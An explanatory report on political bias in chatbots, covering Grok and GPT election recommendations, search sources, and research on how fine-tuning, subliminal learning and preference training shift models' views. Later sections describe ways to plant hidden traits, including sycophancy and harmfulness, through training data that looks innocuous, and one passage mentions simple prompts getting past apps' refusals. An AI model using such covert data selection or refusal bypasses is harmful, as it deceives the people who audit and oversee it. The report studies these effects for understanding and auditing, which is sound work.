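Among answers that named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat in 97% and Grok chose the Republican in 92%. Both models often refused, so these figures fall to 75% and 66% of all answers.

Grok and GPT cited different sources. Grok cited X in 41% of its answers, a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). It also used nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied mostly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) adds that some of the outlets GPT used have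 content partnerships with OpenAI. Such deals could influence which sources a chatbot uses, though these citation patterns don't show that they did.

The queries also differed, with GPT searching more often for candidates' positions on health care and abortion, and Grok for immigration, taxes, energy and crime. GPT sometimes looked up only the Democrat. Grok more often compared the two candidates, and was more likely to choose the Democrat when the Republican had been involved in a major controversy.

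A forced choice can turn a moderate slant in the sources into a nearly uniform result. Suppose a model reads 15 pages about each race and picks the candidate whom more of them favour. If each page independently has a 70% chance of favouring the Republican, the model will pick the Republican in 95% of races. Real pages aren't independent, and models don't simply count them, but Grok could still reach 92% without 92% of its sources favouring Republicans. A small, steady preference in the weights could have the same effect.

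### What happened without search

Convovo also ran 30 races with search off. GPT chose the Democrat 24 times and the Republican once, and refused five times. Grok refused 27 times and chose the Democrat three times. Parikh concluded that GPT's decision came largely from its weights, whereas Grok's depended mainly on its search patterns, search terms and sources.

The results support this conclusion well for GPT. Without search, 24 of its 25 choices were Democrats, almost the same proportion as with search. The evidence is weaker for Grok, because its refusals left only three choices without search, and a model with no preference would pick the same party all three times a quarter of the time. Search may have given Grok its Republican slant, or it may only have provided enough information for Grok to act on a preference it already had.

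The refusals persisted when Convovo expanded the test from 30 races to all 479, turned search off and listed the candidates' names and parties in the question. 林 reports that Grok refused all three times in 441 races, compared with 43 for GPT. Grok's refusals therefore can't be explained by a lack of information about who was running. But Convovo changed both the search setting and the question, and seeing the party labels could itself have made Grok more cautious.

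Convovo added no system prompt to its requests to Grok, yet every request contained about 1,240 extra input tokens that the researchers could neither read nor remove. Begeek suggests these may be hidden instructions, but they could equally be a routine description of the search tool. The search tool explanation would become more likely if the extra tokens disappeared when search was off. Either way, testers can't assume that an API request contains only what they wrote.

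### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI replied that the API test doesn't reflect the usual experience of ChatGPT, and that it designs ChatGPT to be objective by default in political conversations. Convovo's results support the first claim, since the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused to answer the same question.

A later test with real accounts also supports OpenAI. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) had 160 US users put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the vote. Two judge models found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations was switched on, however, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. This small shift came from what the answers emphasised, and their sources and tone did not differ substantially.

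There are two problems with the reply. First, Parikh told reporters that simple prompts got past the apps' refusals, and that the recommendations were then similar to those from the API. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) also reports that chatbots recommended candidates during the campaign. Second, OpenAI sells API access to companies that build their own products on its models, and those products may lack ChatGPT's safeguards. Although the Convovo results are poor evidence of what a typical ChatGPT user sees, they are good evidence that the model chooses Democrats when a product makes it choose.

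### Grokipedia as a source

An owner can also influence chatbots by publishing pages for them to find. In October 2025, Musk's company launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written partly by Grok. Musk promised it would strip the "woke" out of Wikipedia. If competitors' chatbots relied heavily on Grokipedia, Musk's company could influence their answers.

*What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56% of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. The two encyclopedias shared 57 of their 100 most-cited websites, but Grokipedia's list had fewer mainstream news outlets (29, compared with 40) and more academic sources (19, compared with 2). Grokipedia also relied more on social media and other sites with user-written content. A chatbot that cites Grokipedia may therefore be repeating Wikipedia's text or a rewritten version of it, depending on the article.

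AI answers rarely cite Grokipedia. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) reports 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, compared with 24.9 million of Wikipedia. ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode cited Grokipedia most. The marketing firm Profound estimated, in figures published by Storyboard18, that Grokipedia made up 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. This use may not have lasted. Stan Ventures (2026), a search marketing agency, reports that Google's AI Overviews dropped their citations of Grokipedia in February and March 2026 as the site fell in Google's rankings, and that ChatGPT had stopped citing it earlier.

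Grok doesn't seem to rely much on Grokipedia either. Law (2026), in *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in Grok (June 2026)*, ranked the sources Grok cited across more than 1.9 million US queries. Reddit came first with 16.3% of the citations to the top 50 sites, while Wikipedia had 3.4% and X had 1.4%. Grokipedia wasn't on the list, although the site in 50th place had only 0.3%.

These queries covered all subjects, including shopping, so the results may understate use on political questions. X, for example, received 1.4% of citations in the general ranking but appeared in 41% of Grok's answers about the elections. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is large enough that a tester interested in politics should count sources on political questions separately. Citation counts also exclude any Grokipedia text that companies use as training data.

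### Repeating the questions with search off

The basic way to test whether search changes a model's answers is to ask the same questions with search on and off, keeping the model, wording and other settings the same. The tester needs to confirm that the model searched for each answer given with search on, since many products search only when the model decides to.

| With search | Without search | Most likely explanation |
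|---|---|---|
| Slanted | Slanted the same way | Training or the system prompt |
| Slanted | Balanced | The queries or the sources |
| Slanted | Mostly refusals | Unclear, as with Grok 4.7 |
| Balanced | Slanted | The sources offset the model's own lean |

When refusals make the comparison unclear, the tester can save the pages each model found and give both sets to both models with search off. This example uses invented figures for the share of choices that go to Republicans:

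| | Pages Grok found | Pages GPT found |
|---|---|---|
| Grok chooses | 90% | 40% |
| GPT chooses | 50% | 5% |

When each model uses its own pages, the gap between them is 85 points (90 − 5). Replacing Grok's pages with GPT's lowers the share by 50 points for Grok and 45 for GPT, an average of 47.5. Switching from Grok to GPT with the same pages lowers it by 40 points on Grok's pages and 35 on GPT's, an average of 37.5. The two averages add up to 85, so the pages account for slightly more than half of the gap.

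Some of the pages' effect still comes from the model, because it wrote the search queries that returned them. Running Grok's saved queries through GPT's search tool would show how much of the difference comes from the queries and how much from the ranking.

For these checks, the tester needs the answers, the cited pages, and an ordered log of every query and the pages it returned, because the model may have read pages it didn't cite. The tester can then count how many searches cover only one candidate or only the owner's posts. Those counts can show one-sided research even when the final answer sounds balanced.

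## How the choice of training examples shifts views

If a chatbot gives slanted answers with search off and no system prompt, the slant probably comes from its training. The training examples that caused it may never mention the subject of the slanted answers. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, call this effect *ideological generalisation*. In their experiments, training a model on one or two hundred answers about tax policy or country music changed what it wrote about prisons and climate change.

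### Learning the speaker along with the answers

Like a system prompt, fine-tuning examples can bring out views they never mention, because the model associates certain opinions and styles with one another. Someone who argues for low capital taxes in an economics journal, for example, is more likely than average to oppose new environmental rules. Supervised fine-tuning on 200 answers in that economist's manner adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. It could do this by changing only what the model writes about economics, but making the model write like that economist on every subject also works and may be easier to learn. Graham and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that the broad solution was easier when they trained models on harmful examples.

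*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) cites a study in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to give bird names from the 19th century. The model began to act more generally as though it were living in the 19th century.

Faint cues in training examples can add up. Suppose a model's text blends two kinds of speaker, with progressives four times as common as conservatives, and a conservative is 5% more likely than a progressive to give each training answer. A reader could hardly guess the author's politics from one answer. But if training worked like ideal statistical inference, 200 answers would multiply the odds of a conservative speaker by 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and turn odds of 1 to 4 into about 4,300 to 1. If half the answers favored a progressive speaker by the same factor, the cues would cancel out. Real training has a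 much weaker effect, partly because the answers repeat one another's cues.

### Two hundred answers about economics

Graham and colleagues prepared 200 technical economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each. One question is about what determines the best tax base. The right-leaning answer is that taxing capital distorts investment, while the left-leaning answer is to tax capital because the richest people own so much of it. The balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness. All the answers are in dry academic prose, mention no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation check. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each of the three sets of answers.

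A judge model scored each copy's answers on other subjects from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a category of questions k, the shift is

Δₖ = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of the original model

*Breadth* is the range of unrelated categories in which this shift differs significantly from zero. *Amplification* is how much further fine-tuning moves the answers than simply showing the original model some of the same examples in its prompt:

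amplificationₖ = Δₖ(fine-tuned) − Δₖ(prompted)

The scores in this example are invented:

| Category | Original | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisons | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Schools | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Gardening | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Fine-tuning shifts the answers by −0.25 on prisons, −0.15 on schools and −0.01 on gardening. If only the first two shifts are statistically significant, the breadth is two categories out of three. Prompting shifts the answers on prisons by −0.05, so the amplification on prisons is −0.25 − (−0.05) = −0.20. The amplification on schools is −0.10.

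The next table gives the real shifts for five of the ten political and cultural categories, the average of all ten, and a control set of questions about hobbies and practical skills.

| Category | Right-leaning set | Left-leaning set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
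| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Average of all ten | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| Control questions | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

The right-leaning and left-leaning sets both produced significant shifts in all ten categories. The original model averaged about 0.58, and the right-leaning set moved it to roughly 0.38 and the left-leaning set to roughly 0.78. Smaller shifts also appeared in everyday categories such as food and shopping. Answers about physical directions changed too. When asked whether to turn left or right at a fork, or to stir clockwise or anticlockwise, the right-trained models chose right or clockwise more often than the original did, and the left-trained models less often.

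The balanced set moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right in every category. The model starts left of centre, so text that treats both schools of economics equally can still move it to the right. A company could therefore shift its chatbot's politics with training data that a reviewer would call neutral.

Some answers became extreme, mostly in response to leading questions. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-trained model argued that redistributing power typically requires violence or a credible threat of it. On 85 prompts about subjects such as race science and antisemitism, training on the right-leaning set raised average extremity from 0.14 to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on the balanced set also raised it, from 0.14 to 0.29, so more than half of the increase may have come from something other than the right-wing slant, such as a tendency to engage with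 any premise in a detached academic tone.

### The same examples in a prompt

To measure amplification, the researchers put five of the training examples into the original model's system prompt and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five random selections of examples.

On new economics questions, prompting produced most of the shift in answers that training did. Prompting moved answers by −0.21 with right-leaning examples and +0.17 with left-leaning ones, while training moved them by −0.26 and +0.24.

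On other subjects, training added much more to the effect of right-leaning examples than to that of left-leaning ones. Left-leaning examples in the prompt moved the ten-category average by about 0.15, and training on them added only about 0.04. Right-leaning examples in the prompt barely moved the average, but training on them moved it by about 0.20. On criminal justice, right-leaning examples in the prompt moved the model 0.11 to the left, while training on them moved it 0.31 to the right, an amplification of −0.42.

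GPT-4.1's existing lean may explain the difference, since a few examples could be enough to bring out views it already tends to express but not to reverse them. Graham and colleagues suggest prompting as a low-compute way to preview what a training set will do. Prompting would have predicted the effect of the left-leaning set well, but it would have predicted almost no change outside economics for the right-leaning set. Prompting also used five examples while training used 200, so some of the amplification may come from the number of examples rather than from training itself.

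### Music, workplace advice and other ordinary data

The researchers repeated the experiment with less academic material. One pair of datasets contained the model's answers to 100 casual questions about music, with a preference for country in the right-coded set and for pop, indie and hip-hop in the left-coded set. Another pair contained practical business and finance advice. A third contained question-and-answer pages written by people at conservative and libertarian think tanks, such as the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, and at progressive ones, such as the Center for American Progress.

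| Training data | Examples (right / left) | Average shift, right version | Average shift, left version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic economics | 200 / 200 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Business and finance advice | 62 / 62 | −0.13 | +0.15 |
| Music taste | 100 / 100 | −0.22 | +0.15 |
| Think-tank pages | 147 / 92 | −0.07 | +0.11 |

Training examples about music moved the model about as far right as examples about economics did. The music answers aren't entirely free of values, though. When a parent asks what to play for their children, the right-coded answer recommends classics with "lyrics that aren't filthy". Six judge models from different companies labelled music answers and other test material without seeing the researchers' labels, and their labels matched the researchers' 92% of the time. This suggests the link between these tastes and politics is common in the text that models learn from.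 Human readers might agree with the researchers less often.

The workplace dataset has about 50 answers in the style of a human resources consultant. They advise managers on matters such as office attendance and pronouns, and tend to blame systems rather than individuals. This set shifted views left about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics set did. The dataset is realistic, but its result is less surprising than the music result because some of its subjects are already political. The think-tank pages are openly political, and are useful mainly for showing that the effect doesn't depend on text written by another model.

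The clearest evidence that models learn a type of speaker from their training examples comes from answers about food safety. One set of 100 answers was scientifically accurate and scientific in tone. Another aimed to keep the same facts but used the voice of a wellness magazine. On a scale from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous), training on the wellness version raised the score of the model's health answers by 0.48, while training on the scientific version lowered it slightly. The wellness version also made the model less likely to push back when users described dangerous health beliefs. The tone of training examples alone can therefore shift a model's outlook, and checking the examples for factual errors would not reveal this.

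Rewriting the economics answers in ordinary chatbot language weakened their effect, from −0.20 to −0.13 for the right-leaning set and from +0.20 to +0.16 for the left-leaning set. When the answers sound like the usual assistant, the model may be less likely to answer as a different speaker. Graham and colleagues treat this change of speaker as only a partial explanation for the shift in views and leave the underlying cause open.

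### Checks on the result

GPT-4.1 judged the answers of its own fine-tuned copies, which could have distorted the scores, so the researchers had three other models rescore the economics results. The resulting shifts correlated with the original ones at 0.98 or higher.

Other tests needed no judge. In one, the model chose between a left-coded and a right-coded answer to each of 159 questions. The original model picked the left-coded answer 70% of the time, compared with 42% after training on the right-leaning set, 59% after the balanced set and 86% after the left-leaning set. These figures average the results from both orders of the answers, which mattered because reversing the order changed the usual choice of the model trained on the right-leaning set on 40% of the questions.

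Another test used 1,506 questions from Pew surveys of the American public. The original GPT-4.1's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' by 0.047 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Training on right-leaning economics reduced this gap to 0.008, and training on left-leaning economics widened it to 0.072. Training on right-coded music made the model's answers closer to Republicans' by 0.058. On a German voting-advice questionnaire, the same music-trained model agreed most with the far-right AfD, whereas the original agreed most with the Greens.

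The effect was weaker in Gemma-3, an open model with 12 billion weights. Right-leaning economics examples shifted its answers by −0.04 and left-leaning ones by +0.09. The balanced set shifted them by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning set. The judge's scores are therefore little evidence that the slant of the right-leaning answers mattered in Gemma, although the three versions did rank in the expected order on the forced-choice test.

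Companies rarely fine-tune on a single narrow subject, so the researchers also mixed each economics set with an equal number of neutral questions about coding and everyday tasks. This halved the left-leaning set's average shift to +0.10, and the shift was still significant in all ten categories. It reduced the right-leaning set's shift to −0.02, with significant effects only on the environment and science. A commercial training mix dilutes any one subject far more, and these experiments can't show how much of the effect would remain.

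Every model trained on accurate text scored within one percentage point of the original on school mathematics problems. Tests of ability therefore wouldn't reveal the change, as with the characters that Maiya and colleagues trained.

### Why some shifts have no political direction

Terry's study of sports preferences shows that narrow training can disturb a model's political answers without moving them left or right. He fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model, each on about 100 one-line examples that asked for its favourite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from the American South and the other teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal.

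He then asked the models nine political questions, each answered with a number from 0 to 9. On eight of them, the original model put more than 95% of its probability on one number. Both fine-tuned copies spread their probability more widely, and they gave similar answers to most questions. Both expressed more support for gun rights, usually a conservative position, and for abortion, usually a liberal one. Both often answered 0 on support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, while the original answered 5.

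Training two opposite versions makes it possible to separate the effect of the content from the effect of the format. If the versions shift by Δ_A and Δ_B, then

shared effect = (Δ_A + Δ_B) / 2
directional effect = (Δ_B − Δ_A) / 2

For GPT-4.1 and economics, the shifts of −0.20 and +0.20 give a shared effect of 0 and a directional effect of 0.20. In the sports study, the two copies moved together, so most of the change was shared and probably came from the format. Terry suggests that the examples taught the model, which normally denies having opinions, to voice them, or that they made it less coherent. Both could be true. One copy rated its support for gay marriage at 1 and then, when asked why, said it should have been a 9.

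Training examples seem to shift a model's views only when they share a direction that the model already associates with politics. Measured answers from one school of economics meet both conditions, but a list of teams may not. Many people of every political view support Southern teams, and a speaker with 99 different favourites doesn't resemble any particular kind of person. The two studies also used different models and very different tests, which may partly explain their different results.

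Another of Graham and colleagues' datasets falls between these cases. It contains answers to questions about music, written in the voice of a snobbish professor who prefers classical works. The model trained on it moved right on personal relationships (−0.19) but left on the environment (+0.08), and its average across the ten categories barely changed. A snobbish professor is a recognisable kind of speaker, but does not have consistently left-wing or right-wing views.

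The average can stay nearly the same even when a model's answers have changed, as it did between the two releases of Grok. A baseline should therefore also record the spread of answers to each question and the average for each category.

### Neurons that link political topics

Views on different topics may also move together because a model stores them partly in the same place. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons responsible for this shared movement in four small open models. A neuron is a single unit in the network, and its activation is the number it produces as the model processes a text.

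For each of six topics, such as crime or immigration, the researchers fine-tuned a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each model and recorded which neurons' activations differed most between the two. About 4.35% of neurons were in this group for all six topics, and the researchers called them general political neurons. About 0.65% were specific to a topic.

The researchers then copied activations from a right-leaning version of the model into the original as it generated text. Copying the general neurons' activations moved the original model's answers to the right on every topic, while copying those of topic-specific neurons mainly affected answers on the matching topic. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that these neurons influence the answers, because the researchers changed the activations directly.

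Freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning limited the spread to other topics. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average spread fell by about a third, from 0.63 to 0.42, while freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't reduce it. Zhang and colleagues report a reduction of about 20%, which seems to refer to the absolute drop of 0.21. The reduction ranged from 8% for training on science to nearly half for training on crime.

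Two-thirds of the spread remained, so these neurons explain only part of it. The training examples were also openly political, and the test prompts included instructions to express a leaning. Nobody has yet shown that the same neurons produce the effect of training on dry economics or country music.

### Selection that leaves no visible trace

In all the experiments so far, a careful reader could notice a consistent tone or preference in the examples. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) instead describes *subliminal learning*, in which a "student" model acquires a "teacher" model's trait from data that has no meaningful connection to it. The researchers told the teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned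 the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The share of answers in which the student named the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to over 60%. Numbers from a teacher with no such instruction had no comparable effect.

The same thing happened with code and worked solutions to mathematics problems. When the teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 that gave harmful answers, a student trained on its numbers gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions.

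Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. A simplified version, for a student that minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, takes only a few lines. Let teacher and student start from the same weights, and let the teacher's training move its weights by a small amount d. Its outputs on any text then change by roughly Jd, where J is a matrix describing how the outputs respond to each weight. One step of training the student to copy those outputs moves its weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

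d · JᵀJd = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the student moves either towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction, even if the text is only numbers. The argument requires both models to have the same J, so they need to start from the same weights.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, transfer largely required a shared starting model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, probably because they started from the same weights, but other pairs of different models generally could not. Putting the numbers in a prompt instead of training on them never transferred a trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) later found some transfer between small models with different starting weights, but usually far weaker. Among runs that clearly beat the controls, the typical rise in the probability of the target animal was 35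 percentage points for identical models and 0.8 for models that differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data.

Researchers have disagreed about how fragile subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, because the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, reran the comparison with the learning rate tuned separately for each size of add-on, and LoRA strengthened the effect. With about 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, the smallest add-on produced a student that named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for full training. But LoRA isn't necessary, because Feng, Springer and colleagues also found that full training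 could transfer the preference given far more data, and Tang and colleagues observed transfer with full training in a small model.

Nief and colleagues also trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved wolves, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. With the same prompt in place, the student named the wolf in 97.9% of answers. Without a system prompt, it did so in 13.0%, close to the 8.9% for a model without this training. An API test that omits the product's system prompt could therefore miss this kind of preference almost completely.

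Someone can also pass on a trait without generating any text, just by choosing among existing examples. Feng and colleagues describe a method called logit-linear selection, which starts from a collection of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. It scores each pair by

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

Here π is the teacher's probability of writing an answer, p is the user's prompt, r⁺ and r⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, and s is a system prompt describing the trait. Suppose the teacher is normally twice as likely to write the preferred answer as the rejected one, but six times as likely with the system prompt. The pair's score is then w = log 6 − log 2 ≈ 1.1. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores and trains the student on them.

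*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes selecting 25,000 pairs from 740,000 this way. Training on them made models more sycophantic or more harmful than training on a random selection, and the effect carried over to different student models. Every pair came from the original collection, so checking them one by one would reveal no tampering, though checking the whole selection might. The same researchers built a tool that searches for a system prompt that would explain a dataset, and it recovered prompts reflecting the hidden trait.

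It is still unclear whether these methods could give a chatbot a political viewpoint. Most of the traits tested are simple, such as a favourite animal. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a prompted teacher failed to pass on a more complex view, "AI is superior to humans", and passed on simple preferences in only one of four models. Feng and colleagues found that preferences for the United Kingdom and Catholicism did pass through a teacher's filtered answers to ordinary requests, but later work found that such answers often keep subtle traces that people can spot. A company that controls its training data could produce a viewpoint more simply and reliably with ordinary slanted examples.

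### The people and guidelines behind the examples

One person's views can enter a dataset at several points while it is being made, and the finished examples rarely include a record of the decisions that shaped them.

| Decision | How a view can enter | Record that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning examples | The brief describes the perspective that answers should take | The brief, or the prompt given to the model that writes them |
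| Filtering | A reviewer removes more answers from one side | The rejected examples and the reasons |
| Grading | The guidelines reward some positions or framings | The guidelines and individual ratings |
| Choosing a teacher model | The teacher's own lean passes to the student | The teacher's name, version and system prompt |

Graham and colleagues' datasets show how instructions for writing answers can slant training data. Their instructions for the economics answers defined a right-leaning school that emphasises government failure and a left-leaning school that emphasises market failure, and banned partisan language. The training data contains only the questions and answers, not the instructions. One of the researchers produced the left-coded and right-coded music sets and the workplace set in chats with Claude, five to ten examples at a time, and a single employee with access to training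 data could do the same.

Developers' published rules of conduct for their models show part of what they want graders to reward. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should take an objective point of view by default, and under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be even-handed and generally not volunteer political opinions. Even if graders apply a rule perfectly, training may still shift the model's views, as the balanced economics answers showed.

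Less is public about the instructions that data workers receive. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI used training documents to tell its data workers, known as tutors, to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in Grok's answers. Some workers told the outlet that the training seemed to favour right-wing views. Such guidance could affect far more than the topics it names, because graders who consistently mark down one way of talking about race or gender also teach the model to avoid sounding like the kind of person who talks that way. Business Insider reported no measurements of how the instructions affected Grok.

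In June 2025, Musk also publicly asked users of X to reply with "divisive facts" for training Grok, meaning things that were politically incorrect but true. Training on accurate facts could still shift Grok's views, since the economics answers were factually defensible too. If most of the chosen facts offended the same side, they would share a political cue, as the economics and music answers did, and could change Grok's answers on subjects that none of the facts mentioned. The post shows what kind of material Musk wanted, but not which replies, if any, xAI used.

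## Whether preference training changes views set by fine-tuning

Preference training comes after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so it could overwrite the stance a model learned from the fine-tuning examples. Whether it does depends largely on the pairs of answers it uses. If the preferred and rejected answers to a question about immigration take the same position and differ only in tone, the model learns little from the pair about which position to take.

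Bhatia and colleagues measured models' stances throughout SFT and preference training. They conclude that SFT sets a model's expressed values and that preference training rarely changes them. Their evidence about SFT is strong, at least for small models. Their conclusion about preference training fits common public datasets better than preference pairs written to differ in stance. A flaw in their comparison of preference-training methods also makes it hard to tell which method changes views most.

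### Measuring drift during training

The study used Llama 3 base models with 3 and 8 billion weights and Qwen 3 base models with 4 and 8 billion. The researchers trained copies of each on one of two public SFT datasets, WildChat or Alpaca, going through the data three times. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains task-oriented examples that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written ones. The researchers saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and measured each one's expressed values with the same 550 questions on 11 topics.

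*Value drift* is a change in an expressed value between two points in training. The study describes it with two numbers for each stance s (support, neutral or oppose):

drift magnitude = v(s) at the end of the stage − v(s) at the start

drift time = steps until v(s) is within the 95% confidence interval of its peak or low point / total steps in the stage

Suppose a stage lasts 5,500 steps and the neutral share starts at 0.30, reaches 0.66 at step 500 and peaks at 0.68 at the end. The drift magnitude is 0.38. If the confidence interval around the peak runs from 0.64 to 0.72, the drift time is 500/5,500, or 0.09, which means the model made nearly all of its change in the first 9% of the stage.

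### Fine-tuning examples set the stance early

These invented figures resemble a real result from training the smaller Llama model on WildChat, where its neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38 with a drift time of 0.09. On abortion the neutral share rose by 0.73, and the drift time for neutrality was 0.09 on all 11 topics. The change may have been even faster, because the first saved checkpoint falls at roughly 0.09, after about 64,000 training examples.

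Training on Alpaca barely changed the same model's neutral share on immigration (+0.01) but raised its support by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues give overall figures of 72.3% neutral for WildChat and 67% supportive for Alpaca. For example, when asked whether to stop immigration, the Qwen model trained on WildChat replied that it had no personal opinions and listed arguments for both sides. The version trained on Alpaca said stopping it was a bad idea and praised the diversity that immigration brings.

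The researchers think training on WildChat makes models neutral because GPT-3.5 often declined to take sides in the conversations it contains. If so, the new models learned to be neutral from an older chatbot's replies, in data that its compilers hadn't selected for political content.

### Ordinary preference data usually changes less

The researchers then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO to the fine-tuned models, using two popular preference datasets. UltraFeedback contains ratings of answers on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and HH-RLHF contains comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows how much the models' support for each topic changed after training on UltraFeedback.

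| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which is fair for abortion but not for climate change. SimPO lowered the neutral share on climate change by 0.24, about as much as WildChat had raised it in the smaller Llama model (0.25).

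The researchers found that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets often differ only in style or tone, which would explain why most of the changes are small. But style can affect stance. The share of neutral answers fell in all nine combinations of topic and method, possibly because raters prefer direct answers to refusals. When a model stops refusing, it expresses whatever lean it already had.

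### Pairs with opposite stances

To test whether the data or the methods limited the change, the researchers built a dataset in which the answers clearly disagreed. They took 9,453 prompts from the two public datasets and had a larger Qwen model write one answer to each supporting a value and one opposing it. One set of runs trained models to prefer the supporting answers, and another trained them to prefer the opposing ones. Both sets used the same texts, so only the labels could produce a difference between them.

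For the smaller Llama model, already fine-tuned on WildChat, the results on immigration were:

- PPO left support unchanged when the labels favoured support, and raised opposition by 0.08 when they favoured opposition.
- DPO raised support by 0.53 or opposition by 0.46.
- SimPO raised support by 0.15 or opposition by 0.02.

The paper's main text describes the 0.46 as a rise in support, which would mean that training the model to oppose immigration made it more supportive. The appendix shows that opposition rose by 0.46 and support fell by 0.06.

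Bhatia and colleagues conclude from results like these that PPO preserves the earlier stance, that SimPO changes it modestly, and that DPO strongly amplifies a stance the model already holds but only partly instils an opposing one. The appendix gives results for all 11 topics, and their averages fit these conclusions less well. Each cell shows the average rise in support when the labels favoured support, then the average rise in opposition when they favoured opposition.

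| Starting model | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B after WildChat | 0.00 / 0.05 | 0.42 / 0.49 | 0.17 / 0.01 |
| Qwen 4B after WildChat | −0.02 / 0.01 | 0.44 / 0.23 | 0.15 / 0.00 |
| After Alpaca | 0.05 / 0.36 | 0.11 / 0.27 | 0.02 / 0.02 |

Qwen's results fit the description of DPO, but Llama moved slightly further towards opposition than towards support. DPO raised Llama's opposition by more than 0.5 on five of the 11 topics, including a rise of 0.90 on abortion, so opposition must have become its main stance on those five.

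The models trained on Alpaca don't fit the description of PPO either. PPO increased their opposition by 0.37 on immigration and 0.54 on economic policy, and on average it moved them further than DPO did. These results may be unreliable because the appendix gives identical drift magnitudes for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models. This is probably a copying error, in which case the true figures for at least one model are missing.

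*Digital Pantheon* (2026) deliberately used opposed pairs to train a larger model, Gemma-3 with 27 billion weights, to simulate political parties forming coalitions. It first used SFT to make the model speak as a party. It then used DPO to favour partisan answers over neutral or opposing ones, because the researchers considered SFT alone too weak to overcome the model's tendency to answer neutrally.

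### What ties a model to its earlier stance

The starting model that PPO and DPO use for comparison, called the reference, is normally the one that SFT produced. PPO tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π and π_ref are the answer probabilities of the new model and the reference. KL is a measure of how far the first has moved from the second, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the best possible solution is

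π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing this formula for one answer by the same formula for another removes Z:

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Training therefore multiplies the old odds and doesn't replace them. Suppose SFT has left a model with 20% supporting, 75% neutral and 5% opposing answers, and treat each stance as a single answer. If opposition earns one point more reward than the other two, the opposing share ends up as follows:

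| β | Opposing share after training |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6% |
| 1 | 13% |
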